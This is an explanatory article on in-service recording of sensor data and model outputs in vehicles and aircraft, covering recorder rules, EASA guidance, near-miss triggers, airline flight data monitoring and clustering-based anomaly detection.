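# Recording sensor data in aircraft and vehicles to find novel operating conditions

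## Novel operating conditions and the recorders that can capture them

In-service recording means keeping part of what the cameras, radars and other sensors of an aircraft or vehicle measure during ordinary operation, together with what the on-board software computed from those measurements. Engineers use these recordings to study how learned components, such as neural networks that detect runways or pedestrians, behave in service. Developers fit the behaviour of a learned component to data instead of writing it as rules. No dataset covers everything a fleet will encounter, so the component will eventually face a novel operating condition, one that occurs in service but is absent or rare in the data its developers used.

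In a hypothetical case, a person carries a mattress upright across an ordinary city street at dusk. From an approaching car, the mattress looks like a pale rectangle with only two shins and some fingers showing around it. The car's pedestrian detector was trained on a very large number of labelled examples of people, nearly all with the head and torso visible. It outputs nothing for two seconds, then a traffic sign with low confidence, and the driver brakes. A month later, an engineer opens the record of that moment.

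From a speed trace and a brake signal alone, she can tell only that the driver braked, which is routine. To recognise the mattress, she needs the camera images from several seconds before the braking to several seconds after it, because the person may be identifiable only at the kerb. She also needs the detector's output for every frame, including candidates below its confidence threshold. Without those candidates, she can't tell whether the detector missed the person or the planning software ignored the detection. She needs the camera calibration, a common clock for all sensors, the driver's inputs, and the software version, which may have changed twice since the recording. Finally, she needs to know why the recorder kept this clip (a short stretch of data around the moment of interest), because the reason affects what she can conclude about how often such events happen.

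### Novel, rare, dangerous or wrong

The mattress was new to the detector, uncommon on the road, hazardous and misread, all at once. These four properties often come apart.

An input is novel only in relation to a dataset. Suppose that a city licenses a standing scooter with a rain canopy, and within weeks hundreds of them pass every car each day. If the training data contain no examples of these scooters, the input is novel even when the detector correctly marks each rider as a person and the car is waiting at a red light. This kind of novelty arises on its own as datasets age. In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, a paper on collecting vehicle data for machine learning, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) give new vehicle types and micro-mobility as examples of how traffic drifts away from the data.

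An input is rare if it seldom occurs in service. A developer who expects horse-drawn carriages can hire one for a day and film it from every side. If the fleet then encounters only one carriage a year, at a distance, and the model identifies it, the input is rare but not novel.

How dangerous a situation is depends on speeds, distances and friction. A lorry braking hard thirty metres ahead on a wet motorway leaves little margin for avoiding a collision, even though this happens every day across a large fleet, the training data contain thousands of cases, and the detector tracks the lorry without a fault.

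A model error is a mismatch between a model's output and the truth. For example, a car's detector might miss a parked hatchback for half a second in full daylight while the car is stopped in a queue. The scene is as common as any in the dataset, and nobody is at risk.

The distinction matters in practice because a search for one property returns a poor sample of the others. For example, a rule that records hard braking will capture many lorries but no canopied scooters. The literature does not always distinguish these terms. Reis and colleagues, for instance, group novelties, corner cases and edge cases together as rare or critical events to be found by anomaly detection.

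### Inside the design domain and still new

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its specification requires it to work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) represents the ODD as a list of parameters with admissible ranges and, where relevant, distributions. The parameters cover the environment (temperature, rain, brightness), the operation (altitude, speed, pitch) and the health of the system (which failures it must tolerate).

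Road-vehicle engineers apply the term "operational design domain" (ODD) to a whole system. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this the operational domain and reserves "ODD" for the part of the system that contains the machine learning. The narrower domain needs finer detail because developers use its attributes and ranges to check whether a dataset is complete and representative.

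A condition can satisfy every line of such a list and still be new to the model. The mattress scene is in range on every item: a city street, dusk, a dry road, pedestrians present and a speed below 50 km/h. The list specifies a few dozen parameters, while a camera image consists of millions of pixel values, so a great many different scenes fit the same description.

Kaakai and colleagues use a take-off example to show two ways the data and the domain can fail to match. Their hypothetical machine-learning function must handle take-offs at Mach 0 to 0.4 and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Because there is too little training data for airfields below sea level, the designers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and up, while the surrounding function keeps the full range. A take-off from an airfield below sea level is then inside the function's domain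 but outside the model's, a gap the designers know about and can provide for. The second gap, which they don't know about, arises if the product was also meant for heavy cargo aircraft, which can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. In that case a requirement is missing, and the designers will discover it only in operation. They would then have to raise the upper limit, for instance to Mach 0.5.

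The same paper uses the category "Novelty" for the reverse fault, in which data lie inside the domain as described but would lie outside it if the description had at least one more parameter. The hidden share of a pedestrian's body could be such a parameter. This category is narrower than a novel operating condition, which also includes well-described regions of the domain with too few examples. An engineer who finds the mattress clip therefore has both the dataset and the domain description to examine, since more training images will not fix a specification that fails to state how much of a person must be visible.

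### What the existing recorders keep

Aircraft and cars already carry recorders, most of them built for purposes other than capturing novel operating conditions. *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a final rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, is the reference for the car's event data recorder. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) appears in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping.

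| Recorder | Purpose | Content | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-protected flight recorder | Accident investigation | Flight parameters such as altitude, attitude, control positions and engine settings; cockpit sound | Typically the last 25 hours of flight parameters |
| Quick access recorder | Routine analysis by the airline | Largely the same flight parameters, often more of them | Whole flights, until the airline collects the data |
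| Event data recorder (car) | Crash investigation | Speed, braking, throttle and similar signals | 5 seconds before a crash at 2 readings a second; 20 seconds at 10 a second under the newer rule |
| DSSAD under Regulation No. 157 | Showing how the system and the human driver interacted | Dated entries for activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and failures, with reasons and software version | No fixed period; a note to the regulation relates 2,500 timestamps to six months of use |
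| Development recorder | Engineering | Raw camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) data, model outputs, vehicle signals | Seconds around a chosen moment, or whole drives on test vehicles |

Normally, only the development recorder allows replay, which means feeding the recorded input to the model again and getting the same output. A perception model takes in pixels and laser returns, but a crash recorder stores quantities from much later in the processing, such as the car's speed, which can't be used to reconstruct the images. Replay also requires the original timing and calibration and the same software. It needs some data from before the moment being replayed as well, because many perception systems carry information over from one frame to the next.

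An event data recorder stores far less than a recorder of raw sensor data. Suppose, for illustration, that it stores 50 signals at two bytes per reading, ten times a second. Twenty seconds then come to 20 kilobytes. Twenty seconds of raw sensor data at 1 gigabyte a second come to 20 gigabytes, a million times as much. Crash recorders store so little partly because they must save the data while the car is breaking up. The device holds the last seconds in temporary memory and has to copy them to permanent memory even if the electrical system fails. When NHTSA lengthened the record from 5 to 20 seconds, manufacturers petitioned for more time and cited the larger memory and backup capacitors they would need. An advocacy group replied that the extra memory was small, which is consistent with the estimate above of 20 kilobytes for the full record. NHTSA granted a phase-in that starts in September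 2028.

Besides size, event data recorders are limited by when they save data and what they record. A recorder saves its buffer only when a crash or similar physical event crosses a threshold, or when an airbag or other irreversible restraint deploys. If a driver brakes in time to avoid a mattress in the road, the recorder saves nothing. The UN rules for these recorders, as published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, also exclude location, date and time, so an investigator cannot use the record on its own to look up the light or the weather.

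The DSSAD comes closer, since it makes entries without a crash. But Regulation No. 157 only requires its timestamps to be accurate to within one second either way, during which a camera delivers dozens of frames, and the required entries hold no sensor data. Guidance on the DSSAD, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, adds exits from the ODD to the list of events. The mattress would produce no such entry, because the car stayed within its ODD by every parameter in the description. An April 2026 proposal on the regulation for automated driving, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make visual images mandatory from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event. A human investigator could learn a good deal from these images, but whether a model could be rerun on them would depend on the resolution, the compression and the choice of cameras.

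Aircraft have much the same gap. Neither the flight recorder nor the quick access recorder normally keeps camera images, so an airline using a vision-based runway detector could reconstruct an approach in detail and still have no image of the runway the detector missed.

### From the sensor to the next software release

Finding novel conditions therefore requires a recorder of the kind used in development to run in ordinary service, but such a recorder cannot keep everything. Reis and colleagues describe driving data as a stream in which common scenes are massively over-represented, and a vehicle can record and transmit only a limited fraction of it. They conclude that the vehicle itself should select what to keep as the data arise.

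In the case of the mattress, the sensor data first enters a ring buffer, a memory that holds the latest seconds or minutes and overwrites the oldest. The buffer is necessary because an event is usually over before anything marks it as interesting. An on-board rule or score, called a trigger, then decides whether to keep a stretch of data. Here the trigger is a rule about hard braking. When it fires, the recorder waits a few more seconds, copies 20 seconds from the buffer into permanent storage, and attaches the model outputs, the software version and the name of the trigger. The car uploads the clip when it next has a suitable connection.

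Reis and colleagues distinguish two types of trigger. The first, T(x), depends only on the data point and returns true or false. Examples are hard braking and a disagreement between a model's output and the driver's action. The second, T(D, x), also depends on an existing dataset and returns a score. Novelty triggers are of the second type, because an input can be novel only in relation to some dataset D. An on-board novelty trigger must therefore carry a compact substitute for the training data. The braking rule doesn't need one, but it detected the mattress only because a driver happened to react.

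After the upload, an engineer has to find the clip among many thousands, for instance with a text query or by its resemblance to other odd clips. Annotators then label it by outlining the person in each frame and noting what hides the body. Next, the developers assign the clip either to the training data or to a held-out test set, which they keep out of training and tuning so that it gives a fair estimate of the model's performance. They then train and check a new version of the model and release it to the fleet.

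The release also changes what counts as novel. Once D contains a few hundred people behind mattresses and wardrobes, the next one should score low, and the vehicle can use its storage for other data. Reis and colleagues regard this feedback as the main advantage of choosing data on board, though they leave to future work how different measures of dataset quality affect the result.

### An example fleet

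An invented fleet makes the quantities concrete. All of its figures are illustrative and describe no real operator.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1,000 |
| Driving per vehicle | 50 hours a month |
| Raw sensor data | 1 gigabyte a second |
| Clip length | 20 seconds |
| Upload allowance per vehicle | 50 clips a month: 48 triggered, 2 random |
| Novel condition of interest | once per 1,000 hours of driving |

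A random clip is one that the vehicle records at a randomly chosen time, regardless of its triggers. The condition of interest can be a pedestrian mostly hidden by a carried mattress or, more generally, by any carried object.

The fleet drives 50,000 hours a month and meets the condition about 50 times, but a single vehicle meets it on average once every 20 months, too rarely for a driver or an engineer riding along to notice a pattern. Each vehicle is allowed to upload 1,000 of the 180,000 seconds it drives each month. If each vehicle's 50 clips were chosen at random, a given brief moment would have a 1 in 180 chance of being recorded, and the fleet would capture the condition about once every three and a half months. A trigger that fired at every occurrence would capture all 50 each month, out of the 48,000 triggered clips the fleet is allowed to upload.

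## What rules and proposals require to be recorded

The operator of the example fleet chose to upload 50 clips per vehicle each month, but regulators also impose or propose recording duties. A developer who must fit a recorder anyway will want to know whether its data could also be used to find novel conditions. That depends on what the recorder stores and what triggers it. The new road rules cover data fairly close to what is needed, but they mostly require detailed recording only when there is a collision or a fallback. European guidance for aviation calls for recording throughout operation but does not specify how much of a camera image is enough.

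### Aviation: EASA's monitoring and recording objectives

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* is a non-binding concept paper, in its second issue, for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It lists numbered objectives for the applicant (the company seeking approval) and, for some objectives, "anticipated means of compliance" (MOC), which are EASA's early view of how to meet them.

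Under Objective EXP-04, the system should be able to indicate how confident the learned component is in its output. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, both in range and in distribution (Objective EXP-05), and whether its outputs stay within their performance limits (Objective EXP-06). Objective EXP-07 covers similar monitoring of the level of confidence. Objective EXP-08 adds the results of the input, output and confidence monitors to the list of data that the applicant should record.

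Under Objective EXP-09, the applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user. According to MOC EXP-09-1, recording starts automatically before or when the system begins to operate and continues for as long as the system operates, without needing a trigger event.

EASA distinguishes three uses of the data. The organisation that operates the system monitors whether people use it safely, for instance through flight data monitoring. The applicant continuously assesses safety using data from day-to-day operation. EASA's example is checking whether inputs in service have drifted from the original assumptions about the ODD, which is closer to a search for novel operating conditions than anything in the road rules. Official investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents,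 and only this use needs a crash-protected recorder.

MOC EXP-09-2 calls for enough information for the operator and the applicant to detect deviations from expected behaviour and establish the nature, time and severity of each. The information should also allow them to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. EASA sets no retention period, but MOC EXP-09-3 calls for timely and complete access to the data, tools that convert it into a readable format, and the ability to gather it over longer periods for trend analysis.

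Suppose an aircraft with a camera-based runway detector approaches an airfield where wind has blown sand over half the runway markings. Visibility, brightness and altitude are in range, so the range check under EXP-05 finds nothing, and a single approach barely changes the distribution of inputs. The detector finds no runway for two seconds, the pilots land by eye, and nobody files a report. The EXP-07 monitor can flag the moment if the detector's confidence drops, but not if the detector instead confidently mistakes a pale taxiway for the runway. Because the recorder was running throughout, an analyst could still find that error later by comparing the detector's output with the path the aircraft flew.

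She could then see the sand only if the applicant had stored the images. EASA asks for the sequence of inputs and requires the information to be sufficient, but it doesn't fix a resolution, frame rate or compression. If the aircraft's sensors produced as much data as those of the example fleet, a two-hour flight would fill 7.2 terabytes (an illustrative figure), so applicants have a strong reason to propose recording less. One compressed image per second might be enough to recognise sand on a runway, but it would not be enough to replay the detector's failure.

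In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The specifications cover the aviation domains that Article 108 of the EU's AI Act identifies, and EASA intends the framework to allow AI in other domains later. The notice responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. A log of events could contain much less than the record of inputs and outputs in MOC EXP-09-2, so which of the two becomes the binding standard matters a great deal for finding novel conditions.

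### Roads: two UN texts and one recorder

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 treaty on the mutual recognition of vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it would enter into force at the end of January 2027.

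Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty to which the United States is a party. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation into national law, and that a party that cannot do so gives notice of the reason. China already has a corresponding national regulation. Its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that that regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to a session report attached to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

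Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, explained in a report reproduced with UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) that the texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service. A safety case is a documented argument that the system is safe. This approach makes evidence from ordinary driving more important, along with the choice of which parts of that driving to record.

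Both texts require a DSSAD. According to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, the provisions are in Annex 8 of the UN Regulation and Annex 6 of the global one. Chen and Hynd (2025), who advised the UK transport department on the recorder's content, describe how it works in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*. The recorder keeps dated entries like those under Regulation No. 157. When a triggering event occurs, such as a collision or a fallback that the system initiates, it also starts a time series with more detailed data on what happened and how the system responded.

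Chen and Hynd worked with collision investigators to sort data elements into "must haves" and "nice to haves", then specified each priority element so as to limit the recording burden on manufacturers. The resulting specification covers events that an ordinary event data recorder may miss, such as a minor collision with a cyclist.

Images around a triggering event and data on detected objects bring the time series closer to a development clip. UNECE's *Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft UNR submission* (2026) proposed making the images mandatory in the UN Regulation, and its *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) did the same for the global text. UNECE reports that the responsible working party adopted revised amendments to both texts in May. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of papers on vehicle rules, the expert group on recorders approved definitions for the data on detected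 objects in February 2026.

Detected objects are a model's output. If the images were recorded with them, an investigator could see that the model had missed a person behind a mattress. She still couldn't see candidate objects below the detector's confidence threshold unless the manufacturer stored those too. An end-to-end system, which uses a single model for everything from perception to driving decisions, may not even produce a separate list of objects. Japan raised the wider problem with such systems in an October 2026 paper. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they offer little insight into their decisions, and after an accident their behaviour is hard to reproduce and to trace to a cause.

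The mattress scene will rarely trigger a time-series recording. If the person in the driving seat brakes and so switches off the automated system, the recorder logs the deactivation and its time, but no images. If the car drives itself past the mattress with a metre to spare, there is no collision, handover or fallback to record. The scooters with rain canopies leave even less of a record because they cause no conflict. Leaving the ODD does create an entry, but only if the system recognises that it has left, and what the recorder should do afterwards is not yet settled. A UK paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, sets out three possible solutions for one class of automated driving features.

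Retention and access also follow the needs of investigators. Chen and Hynd expect the rules to set a retention period and to let authorised parties retrieve data in a secure, standard format. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 the expert group was still planning guidance on what "readily accessible" means. A team searching for novel conditions instead needs recordings from the whole fleet to arrive without anyone having to read out each car's memory.

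### The dispute over a time-to-collision trigger

A trigger for near misses would capture some of what the DSSAD leaves out, and in autumn 2025 the European Commission tried to have one written into the rules. It would act on the time to collision, the time left before two road users meet if neither changes speed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, gives a formula for two simple cases. When one vehicle follows another,

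time to collision = distance ÷ difference in speed.

For a pedestrian crossing the road, the time to collision is the car's distance from the pedestrian's path divided by the car's speed. A car travelling at 45 km/h (12.5 metres a second) that is 25 metres from the path has a time to collision of 2 seconds. A trigger would start a recording whenever this value fell below a threshold.

Real traffic also contains cyclists who merge at an angle and oncoming cars that cut corners. This is presumably why the Commission and fka, a German engineering company, analysed a "Euclidean" version in September 2025, a term that suggests it uses straight-line distance. GlobalAutoRegs lists the papers that followed. On 31 October, CLEPA, which represents automotive suppliers, and OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers, filed a joint position on the proposed element. The Commission filed its proposal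 to define and apply the trigger on 5 November, the day before the experts met. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sent comments on thresholds later that month. On 2 December the Commission submitted two more proposals, one of which combined a Euclidean and a predicted time to collision.

The Commission makes its wider case for near-miss data in an October 2026 paper on safety indicators, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, because they register risk after it has caused harm, whereas near misses and risky behaviour are leading indicators. The Commission tested several indicators on SHRP2, a large American set of recordings of ordinary drivers that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.832, meaning that it ranks a crash as riskier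 than a stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time. Headway, the distance to the vehicle ahead, reached 0.883.

In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the industry groups OICA and CLEPA argue that sudden deceleration, the vehicle's last stop and the activation of safety systems are unreliable signs of a crash for lorries and buses. They consider sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger for a recorder that must keep time series over several months. They would accept a trigger linked to the restraint system, or a new independent one, alongside a detected collision. A July 2026 proposal for heavy-vehicle recorders, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would hold some captured data in temporary memory until another trigger confirms it or the driver turns off the master switch, because vehicles that stop often would otherwise write to permanent memory so many times that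 it wears out.

A rough calculation for the example fleet supports the worry about volume. It assumes that time to collision follows two bell curves of equal width, one for crashes and one for normal driving, that overlap enough to give the Commission's figure of 0.832. A threshold loose enough to catch 80% of crashes would also trigger on about 30% of normal stretches. The fleet drives 9 million 20-second stretches a month, so this threshold would produce about 2.7 million recordings, against an allowance of 48,000 triggered clips. A threshold strict enough to stay within the allowance would catch only about 12% of crashes. These results are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curves. A practical trigger could also combine several signals.

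A recording without a crash is a false alarm only if the purpose is to investigate crashes. An engineer who wants the mattress clip is looking for such recordings. A time-to-collision trigger has another weakness for her, because the car can calculate the value only for an object it has detected. During the two seconds in which the detector outputs nothing, the car has no distance to use in the calculation unless another sensor supplies one. When the detector then reports a traffic sign, the software may place the sign beside the road and calculate no conflict. The trigger would work best for lorries that brake ahead in plain view, and might fail for people the detector has missed.

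The first version of the rules does not appear to adopt the Commission's position. GlobalAutoRegs reports that by March 2026 the expert group was planning to consider near-miss events in a second phase and wanted the concepts and their contribution to safety clarified first. The timetable for that phase sets October 2027 as an intermediate milestone for proposed amendments and October 2028 as the final one, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

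A trigger that needs no collision may come sooner to ordinary cars. A draft amendment to the UN rules for event data recorders, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would start a recording when the automatic emergency braking system demands braking. GlobalAutoRegs also shows that OICA and CLEPA proposed recording time to collision for such events, from 0 to 5 seconds in steps of 0.1, so they evidently accept storing this value. In the mattress case, the driver braked, but the new trigger would have fired only if the car's own system had also detected the danger.

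### The duty to monitor and report in service

Manufacturers also have to monitor how their vehicles perform after approval. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines in-service monitoring as data that the manufacturer collects, along with data from other sources, to obtain evidence of safety in the field. In-service reporting covers the data that the manufacturer then gives as evidence to recipients including the authorities that approved the vehicle. The definition of monitoring doesn't specify any sensors or any event that starts recording, so it allows a fleet-wide search for novel conditions but doesn't require one.

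The same regulation covers the kind of failure in the mattress scene. It defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a fault, and gives a missed detection as an example. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with similar hazards. The regulation also defines critical scenarios, which include edge cases such as "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". The canopied scooters were also unexpected, but within weeks hundreds of them were passing every car, so a manufacturer that looked only for very rare unexpected conditions would overlook them.

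The regulation applies to fully automated vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes, and to automated valet parking. The European Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment adds provisions for valet parking and removes the limit on how many such vehicles manufacturers can have approved. More vehicles in service will meet more unfamiliar conditions, so an optional search for those conditions becomes more useful.

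The UN texts also require reporting. OICA and CLEPA point out that the definitions of the reporting thresholds follow the triggers of event data recorders. A novel condition that the car passes through without harm would fall well below such a threshold. The second phase may change this, since the Commission proposed amendments on safety management and in-service reporting in October 2026. The UN working party has also set up a task force on exchanging scenario information, which could one day share one manufacturer's discovery with others. GlobalAutoRegs lists both steps, along with NHTSA's plan to update its voluntary guidance in the United States, which may include a chapter on data capture and reporting.

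### The instruments compared

In the table, "raw inputs" means sensor data such as camera images, and "model outputs" means what the learned component computed from them.

| Instrument | Are raw inputs kept? | Are model outputs kept? | Can anything other than a fault, a handover or a collision start a recording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, EXP-08 and EXP-09 (guidance) | Yes in principle, as far as necessary to reconstruct a deviation; image quality left open | Yes, with the results of the monitors | Yes: recording runs whenever the system operates |
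| DSSAD under UN Regulation No. 157 | No | No, only dated entries | Yes, but only for an entry, such as an activation or an emergency manoeuvre |
| DSSAD under UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26: dated entries | No | No | Yes, but only for an entry, such as an activation or an exit from the ODD |
| DSSAD under the same two texts: time series | Images, 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after the trigger | Partly: detected objects | Not for a near miss; experts are discussing this for the second phase |
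| In-service monitoring under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | The definition leaves this open | The definition leaves this open | The definition sets no starting event |
| Event data recorder under UN rules for cars | No | No model outputs from each camera frame | Not at present; a draft adds a demand for automatic emergency braking |

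## How airlines find unusual events in recorded flights

Airlines already do something close to what EASA's guidance describes. They record each flight from start to finish and search the recordings afterwards, so analysts can look for problems that nobody had thought of before takeoff. Airlines call this flight data monitoring (FDM) or, in the United States, flight operational quality assurance (FOQA).

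The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, made flight data monitoring (FDM) a standard for air transport aircraft over 27 tonnes from January 2005, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013). UK and European law now require it. Under the authority's guidance on the UK air operations rules, *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, an operator must include every aircraft in scope. In the United States, FDM programmes are voluntary. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, explains in detail how to run one.

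### From the aircraft to the monthly meeting

Sensors throughout the aircraft feed a data acquisition unit, which supplies both the crash-protected recorder and the quick access recorder. The quick access recorder sometimes stores over 2,000 parameters. Most systems sample a parameter once a second. In 2004 the FAA estimated that a digital aircraft produced an average of about 7.2 megabytes of data a day. For illustration, the sensors on one vehicle in the example fleet would produce that much in about seven milliseconds. Because aircraft produce so little data, an airline can keep everything and select later.

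Maintenance staff collect the recorded data every 3 to 20 days, typically during a scheduled check, unless the aircraft sends it over a wireless link. Software on the ground turns the bits into altitudes, speeds and control positions, using a map that shows which reading each bit belongs to. An outdated map or a faulty sensor can make an ordinary flight look dangerous, so analysts compare the readings with the crash recorder and with what people observed on board. The FAA warns that this validation often takes much longer than airlines expect. A programme usually starts officially three to six months after the first data is recorded.

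Next, the software searches for events. An event is a condition on one or more parameters, often with a minimum duration, and an airline can define several levels of severity for it. For example, the software might count every roll past 45 degrees in the trend figures and flag any roll past 60 degrees for individual investigation. Each airline bases its limits on the aircraft's flight manual, its own procedures and its assessment of risk.

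An analyst then decides whether each event is valid, because a sensor can correctly measure a deviation that doesn't matter. For example, an aircraft that lines up with one runway and then sidesteps to land on a parallel one strays far from the first runway's radio beam, but the crew has done nothing wrong.

The software also takes routine measurements on every flight, such as the highest airspeed on final approach, even if the flight stayed within all limits. These measurements give the airline a baseline, so it can notice a gradual drift before flights start to exceed a limit. In the FAA's sample plan, a monitoring team that includes pilots meets once a month to review the trends and recommend changes.

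### One unstable approach

An approach is stable if, by a set height, the aircraft is on the correct path at the correct speed, with its wheels and flaps in the landing position. The FAA's sample list of events covers these elements separately and leaves most of the limits for the airline to fill in. The table uses invented limits and readings for an aircraft with a reference landing speed of 135 knots.

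| Height above touchdown | Level 1 limit | Level 2 limit | Recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 500 feet | 15 knots above reference speed for 3 seconds | 25 knots above | 157 knots (22 above) for 8 seconds | Level 1 |
| 1,000 to 500 feet | Descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute for 3 seconds | 1,300 feet a minute | 1,150 feet a minute for 6 seconds | Level 1 |
| 500 to 50 feet | 10 knots above reference speed for 3 seconds | 20 knots above | 149 knots (14 above) for 5 seconds | Level 1 |
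| At 500 feet | Landing flaps not set | None | Flaps set at 420 feet | Level 1 |

The descent rate helps to explain what happened. On the usual 3-degree path,

descent rate = ground speed × tan 3°,

or about 5.3 feet a minute for every knot. At 157 knots in still air, an aircraft on that path descends at about 830 feet a minute. This one was descending at 1,150 feet a minute, on a slope of just over 4 degrees. It had probably been too high, and the crew was steepening the descent to get back to the path.

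None of the four events is alarming alone, but an analyst who sees them on one flight will recognise a rushed approach. The airline asks the captain about it through a pilot who is allowed to know who was flying. She says the controller asked her to keep her speed up until five miles from the runway. Over three months, the airline finds the same combination on 30 of 400 approaches to that runway, compared with the 6 it would expect from the 1.5% rate on its other runways. The airline now has reason to raise the matter with air traffic control instead of retraining one crew. The FAA notes that combined data from many flights have proved more useful than detailed data from a single flight for finding the causes of such systemic problems.

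The UK Civil Aviation Authority describes the whole process as a closed loop, in which the airline keeps measuring after it acts. The airline must confirm that the original risk has fallen and that the change has not raised another. For example, if controllers slow the aircraft earlier, the speed events might disappear, but crews might start to arrive at 500 feet with too little engine power.

### Why pilots accept the recordings

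A system that measures every landing could easily be used to discipline pilots, so the FAA regards the agreement between an airline and its pilots as crucial for winning their support. As soon as software processes the data, it hides any details that could identify the crew. Only a gatekeeper, typically a line captain chosen by the pilots' association, can link a flight to its crew, and the airline needs the gatekeeper's consent to follow up on an event with an individual pilot.

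In the FAA's sample plan, analysts have seven working days after the data arrive to check whether an event is valid. The airline then permanently removes the identifying details. It also promises never to discipline a pilot based on the programme's data. The FAA does not use data from an approved programme for enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. It may withdraw its approval if an airline does too little to correct an adverse trend it has seen. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also protects information that the agency receives from these programmes.

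The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* has similar terms. Airline management and crew representatives sign a written procedure that lets only authorised people, identified by their position, access the data. The procedure also sets out how to get feedback from a crew without revealing who they are.

These protections make it harder to investigate novel conditions. Flight parameters do not show what the crew saw, and once the airline has deleted the link to the crew, nobody can ask them whether, for example, sand covered half the runway. A monthly analysis will often reach an unusual flight after the seven days have passed.

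### Flights that fit no known pattern

Threshold events detect only the problems that somebody thought to define. They can also miss unusual combinations of individually normal values. For example, a heavy aircraft needs high take-off power and a light one does not, so high power at a low weight is unusual, but both values may be within their limits.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data*, looked for unusual flights by grouping similar take-offs and picking out those that fitted no group. Their data covered 10,674 flights by one airline's Boeing 777 fleet over eleven months. With the help of experts, they chose nine of the 104 recorded parameters: height, airspeed, vertical speed, weight, flap angle, angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing), roll, pitch and engine fan speed. Ninety seconds of these parameters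 gave 810 numbers for each take-off. Because many of these numbers rise and fall together, the researchers could compress them to 98 and keep 99% of the information.

Their model describes normal take-offs as a mixture of clusters in this 98-dimensional space. The probability density of a take-off x is

p(x) = w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + … + w_K g_K(x).

Each g is a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and spread, and the weights w, which add up to 1, give the share of take-offs in each cluster. For the full dataset, three clusters scored best on a statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary complexity. The fitting procedure estimates the outliers and the clusters together, because a few very unusual flights could otherwise shift a cluster's centre towards them.

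A take-off counts as an outlier if the logarithm of p(x) is at or below a threshold. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the initial flights fell below it. They suggest that an airline consider how many flights its staff can review by hand each month when setting the threshold.

Refitting the model to all past flights every month would take a lot of time and memory, so the researchers update it in batches. They score the new flights and add any outliers to a pool of earlier ones. A second clustering method then searches the pool for dense groups, which become new clusters. The centre of each existing cluster moves according to the number of new flights it receives:

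new centre = (1 − s) × old centre + s × centre of the new flights,

where s is the new flights' share of the cluster. For instance, if 900 old flights had an average pitch of 14 degrees at a given second and 100 new ones average 16, s is 0.1 and the centre moves to 14.2 degrees (illustrative figures). Finally, the procedure merges any clusters that statistical tests cannot tell apart. These updates are approximate, and the researchers recommend a full refit once the new flights are about as numerous as the original ones.

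Zhao and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a new pattern by holding back 99% of the flights in one cluster and then adding them in five batches. The method recovered the missing cluster, which contained flights by fairly heavy aircraft that departed straight ahead. Each update took about half a second or less, compared with 34 to 43 seconds for a full refit.

The method picked out 14 unusual take-offs:

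- five with high power for a relatively light aircraft
- two with low power and a slow climb
- two with an early flap change
- one in which the take-off phase started late
- three with abnormal angles of attack, possibly because of sensor or recording faults
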